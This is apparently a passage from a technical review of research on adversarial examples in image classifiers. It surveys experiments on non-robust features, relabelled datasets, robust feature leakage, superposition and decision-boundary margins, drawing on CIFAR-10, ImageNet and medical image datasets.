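Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The new network learned to recognise dogs even though D_det contained no images that both looked like dogs and were labelled as dogs, and D_rand contained very few.

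The ImageNet percentages are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes that were combined into nine broad ones. If the test images keep those proportions, a classifier that always outputs "dog" would score about 58%. Label frequencies cannot explain the results, though, because D_rand spreads its labels evenly and D_det gives the dogs another label. Even so, the classifier trained on D_det could have scored 64.4% overall while doing poorly on the smaller classes.

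Engstrom and colleagues conclude from these results that the standard attack changes patterns that help classify new, unaltered images. The results are evidence against the common view that the perturbation merely exploits a quirk of the first network, such as a large weight on a pattern that has nothing to do with frogs. If that were so, the new network would have learned to associate that pattern with "frog", which would not have helped it recognise real frogs.

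Chance and repeated use of the same test images are unlikely to explain these results. The networks trained on D_rand and D_det scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers later collected to resemble CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Ilyas and colleagues also reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at its highest point, because held-out images from the relabelled sets cannot indicate how well a network will do on real images.

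### Robust features that leak into the random labels

In D_rand, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its label before the attack. The attack can create a link between them, because it also moves robust features slightly towards the target. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature f that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. This feature is robust, since the attacker can lower a cat's value only to 0.9.

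Under random labels, f is 1.1 for a cat perturbed towards "cat" and 0.9 for a cat perturbed towards "dog". For dogs perturbed towards "cat" and "dog", f is −0.9 and −1.1. The average of f is therefore (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". The correlation is weak, but a linear classifier that learns it will give f a positive weight and then classify every unaltered cat and dog correctly. It would have learned a robust feature from a dataset that was supposed to contain only non-robust ones.

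The same attack has a different result under fixed labels. Every cat has the label "dog" and an f value of 0.9, while every dog has the label "cat" and an f value of −0.9. A classifier that learns from f will give it a negative weight and misclassify all unaltered cats and dogs. Robust features in D_det therefore lower test accuracy, and the non-robust features have to outweigh them. This makes D_det the stricter test, even though classifiers trained on it are less accurate.

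In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a classifier could learn from robust features in each set. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten features, one for each class. Because these features are linear, he could prove that for at least 80% of the test images, no perturbation of length up to 0.25 changes the robust classifier's prediction. He then trained new linear classifiers on the relabelled images using only those ten features.

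On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier trained on D_rand reached 23.5% accuracy and the one trained on D_det reached 6.81%. Random guessing gives 10%, so robust features had leaked into D_rand, while in D_det they favored the wrong classes. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the result for restricted ImageNet. The corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the leak could account for a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests.

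Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from robust features than ten linear ones can. The figure also measures only what a classifier could learn from the leak. The network that reached 63.3% may have used the robust features less, or hardly at all, if the non-robust ones were easier to learn.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that the concern was valid and had been one of their main reasons for building D_det. In their view, D_rand still shows that networks can learn from images that people would consider mislabelled, and D_det shows that non-robust features are enough to classify real images. They had also measured which kind of feature the network trained on D_det relied on more. It gave 43.7% of the test images their true label, as expected if it used the non-robust features, and 16.2% the shifted label, as expected if it used the visible content.

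The same measurement gave very different results when a robust network guided the perturbations, which left the attack few non-robust features to use. A network trained on this version of D_det gave only 5.8% of the test images their true label and 65.5% the shifted one, so it had mostly learned the shifted labels, such as "frog" for dogs. Training on the robust version of D_rand still led to 25.2% accuracy, close to Goh's 23.5%, which is further evidence that small changes to robust features can convey some information about the label.

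### Replications with other attacks

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the D_det experiment with a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and larger budgets:

| Perturbation in D_det | Test images given their true label | Test images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 0.5 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Euclidean, 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
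| Maximum norm, 8/255 (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 40.4% |

The main result holds in every row, but under the maximum-norm attack the network followed the visible content more often than the non-robust features. It still gave 23.7% of the test images their true label, which is too many to be explained by ordinary mistakes. If the network had learned only the shifted labels and spread its errors evenly over the other nine classes, about 6.6% of the images would have received their true label by accident.

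Goh also replicated the experiments, using both D_det and D_rand. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019), he and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, and none of the invited commentators reported a failed replication. Nakkiran also trained networks on the published robustified images, and the networks seemed fairly robust.

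Nakkiran pointed out that D_det can be adapted into an attack on training data. Suppose someone perturbs every dog towards "frog" as before but keeps the correct label "dog". This is D_det with every label moved back by one class, so the trained network's predictions also move back by one, and it would call ordinary dogs "deer". Going by the original experiment, the network would give 43.7% of unaltered test images the preceding class's label, even though every training label was correct and every change was too small to notice.

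### Learning from wrong labels without any perturbation

A network can also learn from wrong labels on unaltered pictures. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then ran it on all 50,000 training images, kept the 18,768 it misclassified and labelled them with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

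He obtained a more surprising result with images from a different task. A network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST assigned a digit label to each picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on the clothing images with these labels then classified 91.04% of MNIST digits correctly.

Wallace attributes both results, as well as those of Ilyas and colleagues, to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about how it classifies images. On this account, the perturbations in D_rand and D_det are just one way to pass on that information.

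Ilyas and colleagues agree that the new network acquires the old one's features, and say that this is their own hypothesis. Those features must be useful on new images, or the new network would do badly on them. They also suggest that if the old network in Wallace's first experiment called a horse on grass a "frog", the new one might have learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true.

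Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is not in itself a sign of non-robust features. A green background is visible and survives a small perturbation. D_det is different because its labels depend only on the original class, not on anything the old network detected in the picture. Information from that network can reach the new one only through a perturbation that people can barely see.

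*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes the two datasets as showing that non-robust features can account for much, if not all, of the high accuracy of networks on such images. But the accuracy of a network that has little else to learn from doesn't show how heavily an ordinary network relies on those features when clear robust ones are also available.

### Why one network's adversarial examples fool another

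An adversarial example made for one network often fools others. In Nakkiran's tests, perturbations that pushed one ResNet-18 towards a chosen label had the same effect on a freshly trained ResNet-18 82.5% of the time with the Euclidean budget of 2.5, and 52.1% of the time with the maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

Useful non-robust features could explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. If these features are properties of the data, networks trained separately on similar data will learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a feature will affect every network that learned it. Li and Li's model of image patches, in which the perturbation depends only on the data, led to a similar prediction.

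To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the D_det images made with a ResNet-50. Those images contain the non-robust features that the ResNet-50 uses, so an architecture's accuracy on the ordinary test set indicates how well it can learn them. They also trained each architecture on the original data in the standard way and measured how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from D_det. The pattern remained when an attack counted as successful only if the network being tested output the attacker's chosen label.

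Five architectures are too few to establish much more than a trend. An architecture that closely resembles the ResNet-50 might do well on its perturbed images and be vulnerable to its adversarial examples for some other reason, such as processing neighbouring pixels in a similar way. Engstrom and colleagues note that some non-robust features may be learnable only by certain architectures, so the data alone don't determine which of them a network will use.

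The evidence does not extend to all adversarial examples either. The experiments show that useful non-robust features exist in these datasets and that networks can learn them, but Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that carry no such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also discusses the distinction between adversarial examples with and without these features. Engstrom and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can have other causes, but argue that fixing those causes would not be enough, because a network that still relied on useful non-robust features would remain vulnerable.

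### Medical images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist mostly of images of everyday objects. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for useful non-robust features in five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The datasets cover tissue samples (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasounds (BreastMNIST).

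For each set, they trained a convolutional network on the original images at 32 by 32 pixels. They then took every training image that the network classified correctly, perturbed it towards a random class by at most 4/255 per value, and relabelled it as that class. This is the D_rand procedure with a maximum-norm budget. They trained a second network of the same design on the relabelled images and tested it on the original test set. None of the networks was pretrained on other images, which might have supplied extra features.

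To find out how well robust features do, Mouton and colleagues trained a third network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL measures how much the probabilities for the perturbed image differ from those for the original. They set β to 5, which heavily penalizes predictions that change under attack. Because some diagnoses are much more common than others, they report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

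Networks trained only on the relabelled images did well above chance on all five sets. They reached 59.24% on the tissue samples, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, compared with 50%. Networks with standard training, which had access to all features, did best on all five, and adversarially trained networks came second. On the tissue samples, standard training reached 88.55% and adversarial training 76.08%. On the retinal scans, the figures were 82.90% and 72.60%.

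Under AutoAttack with the same budget of 4/255, the networks with standard training, on either the original or the relabelled images, fell to almost 0%. The adversarially trained networks kept most of their accuracy:

| Images | Balanced accuracy, unaltered images | Balanced accuracy under AutoAttack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices of organs | 73.71% | 67.88% | 5.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% | 9.8 |
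| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% | 10.0 |
| Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% | 13.6 |
| Tissue samples | 76.08% | 57.45% | 18.6 |

The evidence for non-robust features is weaker here than on CIFAR-10 because Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, not fixed ones. Some of the 59.24% on tissue samples may therefore come from leaked robust features, as Goh found in D_rand. The 2 to 12 points of accuracy lost with adversarial training are only a rough estimate of what non-robust features contribute. Adversarial training also needs more data, so part of the loss could come from robust features that the network failed to learn well.

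Mouton and colleagues also tested all the networks on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images after changes such as blurring, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. None of these changes is tailored to a particular network. The adversarially trained networks did best on every set except the chest X-rays. They averaged 45.78% on the tissue samples, compared with 24.89% for standard training, and 60.90% on the retinal scans, compared with 27.72%. The networks trained on relabelled images fell to just above chance on every set except the chest X-rays, where they still did well.

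They attribute the fall to the use of non-robust features. The comparison fits that explanation but cannot rule out others, since adversarial training may also make a network less sensitive to noise and blur in other ways. Doubling the budget to 8/255 did not change the overall results on uncorrupted images. They did not train any network on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap, and they have not yet tested scans from other hospitals, larger images or other types of network.

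## Does the weakness lie in the data or in the network?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples come at least partly from the data, because networks can learn to classify real photographs from patterns that people barely notice. The rival view is that adversarial examples come from bugs in a particular network, such as a decision boundary that runs too close to the images because the training set was too small to determine its position.

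The difference matters when defending a classifier, because removing a bug need not reduce accuracy, whereas a network that stops using a predictive pattern loses the information in it.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class, and that direction may contain real features of the class. For example, perturbing a dog towards "airplane" could make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes often have sky behind them. Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network without adding such features. He trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights, then searched within the budget for an image x′ that minimises

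$$\mathcal{L}(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathcal{L}(f_i,x',y)$$

The first term is small when the attacked network f outputs the target t, and the second is small when the other ten networks still output the true label y. A bluer background would push all eleven networks towards "airplane", so the second term penalizes it.

With a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time. They made a new network that was not used in the search predict the target only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary perturbations did so 52.1% of the time. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, the figures were 99.3% for the attacked network and 1.7% for a new one.

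Nakkiran then repeated the D_det experiment, in which every dog image is labeled "frog", using the new maximum-norm perturbations. The trained network assigned the shifted label to 75.9% of ordinary test images and the true label to only 2.5%, down from 23.7% with the usual attack. It had therefore learned the visible content of the training images and almost nothing from the perturbations.

This test has a weakness because its second term also rewards changes that make the ten networks more confident of the original class. In D_det such changes favour the shifted label, which could lower the score even if the perturbations contained some features of the target. Random labels avoid the problem because the original class is unrelated to the label. Crawford and colleagues ran that version for *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network reached 11.3% accuracy, close to the 10%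 expected from guessing, whereas ordinary perturbations gave 62.0%.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern in it. Each image is all white (pixel values of 1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value, and one label in ten is wrong. Average brightness separates the two classes perfectly, even after an attacker has changed every value by almost 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one epoch, but once it matched 99.9% of the training labels, a perturbation of 0.01 flipped its output on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels made it fragile, because a network that labels one white image "black" and its near neighbours "white" has to change its output steeply over a very short distance.

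In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist and said they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause. They also saw his result as support for their explanation of transfer, since new networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. When they added his dataset to their comparison of five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

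Nakkiran's other objection is harder to answer. He considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a fragile function that agrees with it on all real images and differs only on perturbed ones. For example, the overfitted network's output on the black and white squares meets the definition because it is correlated with the label and an attacker can reverse it, but the data contain no fragile pattern. Finding a useful non-robust feature inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the weakness comes from the data.

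### How much of an ordinary attack uses the data

Nakkiran had to search for his perturbations deliberately. Crawford and colleagues estimated how often an ordinary attack produces the same kind, which they call adversarial bugs. They trained four more networks with the same architecture and training as the attacked one, starting from different random weights, and averaged the class probabilities. Writing f̃ for this average, their score for an original image x and its perturbed version x_adv is

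$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two lists of probabilities are. The denominator is the average distance between the outputs for two unaltered images, one from the original class y and one from the target class t. Suppose an attack makes one network call a cat a dog. If the other four networks give the altered picture almost the same probabilities as the original, the score is near 0 and the perturbation exploits a bug in the attacked network. If their output differs as much as it would between a typical cat and a typical dog, the score is 1.

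The score assumes that networks trained in the same way learn the same features, so a useful pattern that only one network learned would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs.

To check that the score separates two real kinds of perturbation, they took adversarial images with perturbations limited to 16/255 and applied the random changes used during training (flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts). A network trained with these changes should rely on features that survive them. Ordinary adversarial images kept their target label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images made with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% of which reverted to the original image's label.

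The mix in ordinary attacks depends heavily on the budget. For CIFAR-10 networks, this table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 and so look like bugs. Dashes mark budgets that Crawford and colleagues did not report for that network.

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Standard training on robustified images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
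| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

With standard training, most successful attacks at 1/255 exploit bugs, and almost none do at 8/255. Each attack takes 100 steps and keeps lowering the loss after the label has flipped, so with a larger budget it goes on to change patterns that all the networks use. Nakkiran's attack succeeded at 8/255 while avoiding those patterns, so attacks can still exploit bugs at that size.

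The high percentages for adversarial training are shares of a much smaller number of successful attacks. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 61.6%, against 0.7% for standard training. Bugs therefore account for errors on at most about 14% of the adversarially trained network's test images.

Crawford and colleagues also found that bugs lie in sharp dips of the loss, where a slight further change to the image restores the original label. This led them to test sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that perturbs the network's weights w instead of the images:

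$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}\mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon,x,y)\Big]$$

Here ρ limits the change to the weights. At 1/255, this training raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and lowered the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. At 5/255, robust accuracy was 0.7% with either method.

Earlier researchers had suggested that sharpness-aware training helps because networks learn more robust features. Crawford and colleagues tested this by measuring the smallest perturbation that fools a network when the attack follows the gradient of the other four networks. Such a perturbation has to work through patterns that the networks share. The smallest perturbation averaged about 3.3 colour steps per value both with and without sharpness-aware training, and 13 steps with adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training thus removed many bugs but left the shared patterns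 as fragile as before, as one would expect if the two weaknesses have different causes.

### Patterns that help only one kind of training

Ilyas and colleagues judged a feature's usefulness only by how well it predicts class labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that this test is too narrow, because a pattern that captures something real about an object should also help under other kinds of training.

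Li and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that do not use labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar outputs to two altered versions of the same picture and different outputs to different pictures. In masked-image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise. After each kind of training, they kept the network fixed, trained a linear classifier on its internal representation, and measured the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images.

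The training data were images filtered by a robust network and images filtered by an ordinary one, both made with the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. Each score is a method's accuracy with the filtered images divided by its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10, to allow for differences between the methods. The robust features scored at least 0.791 with all four methods. The non-robust features did well with supervised training, but scored as low as 0.307 with the other methods.

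Li and colleagues also extracted fragile patterns from networks trained without labels. A new contrastive network trained on images containing another contrastive network's fragile patterns reached 60.02% accuracy. Supervised training on the same images gave 18.71%, and masked-image modelling gave 10.09%, about the level of guessing. Each training method seems to have its own fragile patterns.

Adversarial examples followed the same divisions, transferring well between three supervised networks with different architectures and poorly between networks trained with different methods. However, this separation depends partly on the details of the attack. An attack on the full contrastive objective reduced accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, but a simplified attack, which pushed the network's representation away from that of the original picture, reduced it to 33.20%.

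If a pattern's usefulness depends on the training objective, the data alone do not determine which patterns make a network vulnerable. Changing or combining objectives might then remove some of the weakness, and Li and colleagues suggest adversarial training with several objectives at once. They also describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one kind of training rather than real features of the images.

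The experiments do not support so strong a conclusion. Training a network to fill in missing patches of a truck does little to make it represent a faint pattern linked to the label "dog", however reliably the pattern predicts that label. The pattern's poor score shows that it helps little in rebuilding pictures. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that such patterns predict labels, and the good results with supervised training are consistent with that claim.

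### The robustness gap of robustified images

If the weakness came only from features in the data, standard training on images that contain only robust features should produce a robust network. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with robustified CIFAR-10 images. Standard training on these images gave 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for standard training on the original images. At 8/255, standard training on the robustified images gave only 2.0%, whereas adversarial training on the original images gave 61.6%.

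Li and colleagues found a similar weakness with AutoAttack. At 4/255, a supervised network trained on robustified images had a robust accuracy of 12.37%. Training details explain part of the disagreement in earlier work. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, random flips and crops raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49%, and neither was used in an earlier experiment where robustified images gave no robustness. For networks trained on robustified images without labels, robust accuracy at 4/255 fell as low as 0.23%. Li and colleagues concluded that robust features are not enough, and that some of the vulnerability must come from the network.

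Bugs in the network cannot account for most of the gap. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 on the network trained on robustified images scored below 0.1. Most of these attacks changed patterns that similar networks share.

Crawford and colleagues concluded that non-robust features had come back. To test this, they used the network trained on robustified images as a filter to build another dataset. The new images still looked like the search's starting images, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. The network had apparently learned non-robust features from images that were meant to contain none. This evidence is a visual comparison, so it gives little indication of how large a part those features played.

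A robust feature can be built from many fragile ones, much as a sum of weak signals is more reliable than any single signal. Reproducing the robust feature in an image then also reproduces some of its fragile parts, and a network trained in the standard way can use those parts separately. If Crawford and colleagues are right, the gap shows how hard it is to put only robust features into a dataset, and is not evidence that robust features are too weak to protect a network.

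Li and colleagues also question whether robust features exist in real datasets, or at least whether they can be extracted. The doubt about extraction is better founded than the doubt about existence, which, taken literally, conflicts with the success of adversarial training. The output of an adversarially trained classifier is itself a function of the image that stays correlated with the label under the strongest known attacks.

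### Features that share dimensions

The bugs so far have come from too little data or from wrong labels. A network can also be fragile because it has too little room for its features. Each feature in a layer often corresponds to a direction, and the network reads the feature by measuring how far the activations extend along that direction. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some directions to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in small networks that compress a list of features and then rebuild it.

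In one of their networks, five features share two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and θ₁ᵢ is the angle between its direction and that of feature 1, the reading for feature 1 is

$$r_1=a_1+\sum_{i\neq 1}a_i\cos\theta_{1i}$$

The cosine is 0.31 for the two neighbouring corners and −0.81 for the two far ones. If only a neighbouring feature is present, with strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 0.31 instead of 0. The network can correct this by subtracting a fixed amount and setting negative results to zero. This works well when few features are present at once.

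An attacker can change all the inputs together. With a limit of 0.1 per input, raising feature 1 and its neighbours and lowering the far features moves the reading by

$$0.1\times(1+2\times0.31+2\times0.81)\approx0.32$$

With five separate dimensions, the same budget would move it by only 0.1. The extra movement comes from features whose only connection to feature 1 is that they share its space.

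Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. More data would not help, because superposition is the best solution for features that are rarely present. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect between superposition and vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and increased superposition by making the features rarer. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, with one marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the data, but they argue that this should make the networks seem less vulnerable. In the other direction, adversarial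 training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average overlap between features was about half as large as in ordinary networks.

They could not change superposition directly in a real image network, so with ResNet-18 they tested only whether adversarial training reduces it. They trained sparse autoencoders for ImageNet networks that had been trained with Euclidean budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. Activations in superposition should be harder to rebuild. When allowed the same number of dictionary features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Adversarial images also activated more dictionary features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average number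 activated from 126 to 351.

The ResNet-18 results are indirect evidence. A robust network's activations might be easier to reconstruct because it represents fewer features. In the toy model of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, adversarial training dropped exactly the features that were non-robust in the data, which left fewer to fit into the same space. The ResNet-18 results could therefore arise whether the weakness lies in the data or in the network.

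In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues worked out which perturbations interference should produce. In their artificial task, each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they can recalculate it after any attack. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer dimensions than classes, but 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example when the two numbers were equal. The data contained neither wrong labels nor a fragile pattern, so compressing the classes into fewer dimensions was enough to create the weakness.

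For an attack from class j to class k, the best Euclidean perturbation in this linear network is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found were nearly parallel to this prediction. Their cosine similarity with it, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored 0.

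The same calculation could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks tend to place features that often occur together in directions that interfere little, so correlations in the data help determine the layout. When Stevinson and colleagues used uncorrelated data, networks with different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks settled on almost the same layout, and 98% transferred.

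For real images, they placed a narrow layer before the last step of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and used the class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions, attacks still succeeded but the correlation was 0.16, so interference between class directions evidently explains little about those attacks. It may matter more in networks with strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. In a network without a narrow layer, raising the penalty reduced the number of dimensions used from 29 to 6 and increased the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

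### Why a network can learn from wrong labels

Any explanation of adversarial examples also has to account for the success of training on relabelled images. A linear classifier shows how a tiny perturbation can outweigh everything visible in a picture. Suppose there are two labels, +1 and −1, and the old classifier's weights point in the direction u. Each of n images xᵢ receives a random label tᵢ and a perturbation of length ε towards that label, which is εtᵢu. When gradient descent starts from zero, a linear classifier's weights are a sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label and some positive amount. If those amounts are equal, the new weights are proportional to

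$$\sum_i t_i\,(x_i+\varepsilon t_i u)=\sum_i t_i x_i+n\varepsilon u$$

because tᵢ² = 1. The visible contents have random signs and mostly cancel, while the perturbations all add up in the same direction. For 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size, with pixel values that have a standard deviation of 0.25, the visible part has a length of about 3,100. With ε = 0.5 the perturbation part has a length of 25,000. The new classifier therefore points largely in the old one's direction and will classify ordinary images in much the same way.

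Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved results of this kind for networks with one hidden layer trained on images that are all at right angles to each other. They showed that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a network to learn from. Under mild conditions, the decision boundary learned from perturbations matches the one learned from ordinary images except in certain regions. The proof in their later paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), holds for any data distribution but requires very wide two-layer networks.

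These results explain how the information passes from one network to another, but they don't establish where it came from. In the linear example, u is whatever direction the old classifier used, which could be robust or fragile.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a geometric explanation that doesn't require fragile features in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). In their model, natural images lie on a thin sheet, and the decision boundary follows it closely. For their example classes, cats and guacamole, the boundary passes a small distance ε below the cat pictures and ε above the guacamole pictures, and the network classifies everything above the boundary as cat. An attacker can therefore get a cat classified as guacamole by moving the picture down by 2ε, or a guacamole classified as cat by moving it up by the same distance.

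A new network trained on the moved pictures and their new labels also places its boundary ε away from its training images. Where a cat picture was moved to −2ε and labeled "guacamole", the boundary runs ε above the moved picture, at −ε. The original cat, at height 0, is above this boundary, so the new network correctly classifies it as a cat. The same reasoning applies to guacamole, with the directions reversed.

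In the dimpled model, every natural image has height 0, so height does not predict the label. This contradicts Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, in which the perturbations change patterns that are useful on natural images. The model also assumes that boundaries stay close to the training images. It is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran's experiment, where a new network learned nothing from perturbations that had the same size limit and the same labels. His perturbations must differ from ordinary ones in something other than label and size of shift, and the model does not include that difference.

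### Which explanations are compatible

Useful non-robust features, overfitting and superposition can each make a network vulnerable, and the same network can have all three. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, while Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that it is the primary cause. The overfitted network on black and white squares is evidence against explaining vulnerability by superposition alone, as are the successful attacks on vision transformers whose class directions barely overlapped.

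The explanations disagree more sharply about transfer. Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a sign that a perturbation changes patterns in the data, and the ensemble score of Crawford and colleagues depends on the same idea. But the 98% transfer in the artificial task came from similar layouts inside the networks. An attack that exploits the same interference in all five networks would get a high score and so count as using patterns in the data, even if it depended on the networks having too few dimensions. Training networks with different numbers of dimensions on the same photographs could help to separate the two explanations. If transfer comes from predictive patterns, it should mostly persist when the networks have more dimensions.

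Some of the remaining conflict is over what "feature" means. Stevinson and colleagues write that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features it shares space with. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a particular function of the pixels, so a function with interference and one without it are different features. Under that definition, both statements can be true. It is still unclear whether a network computes the fragile function because it predicts the label better or because the network lacks the capacity to compute one with less interference. The answer determines whether extra capacity would make the network more robust without reducing its accuracy.

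## Experiments that plant or remove features

Pictures of airplanes differ from pictures of frogs in colour, outline, background and fine texture, and nobody has a complete list of the differences. If a network trained on them reacts to blue, the reason could be the sky in the training pictures or how the network is built. The rebuilt training sets of Ilyas and colleagues only partly solve this problem, because a trained network determined which features changed and nobody could say what those features were.

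Researchers can plant a feature of known strength in a dataset, or remove one, and train the same kind of network on the original and modified versions. Everything else stays fixed, so a consistent difference between the trained networks must come from the change to the data.

### Margins along chosen directions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how far an image can move in chosen directions before its label changes. For a set of directions S, the margin of an image x is the length of the smallest perturbation within S that changes the network's output F:

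$$\|\delta_S(x)\|_2,\qquad \delta_S(x)=\underset{\delta\in S}{\arg\min}\;\|\delta\|_2\;\;\text{such that}\;\;F(x+\delta)\neq F(x)$$

A small margin means that the decision boundary is close in those directions, while a very large one means that the network is nearly invariant to changes there. Exact margins are infeasible to compute for deep networks, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated them with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest point across the boundary, and restricted the search to S.

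The choice of directions matters because the decision boundary is usually far from an image in random directions but very close in an adversarial direction, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains.

To check that margins reveal which features a network uses, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a dataset with only one. Each input has 100 numbers. One of them is ε for one class and −ε for the other, and the remaining 99 are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation then mixes all the numbers together, so that the useful direction doesn't coincide with any single input. With ε = 5, a network with ten hidden layers learned to classify every test point correctly from 10,000 examples. These are its margins on 1,000 points:

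| Directions searched | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 noise directions together | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
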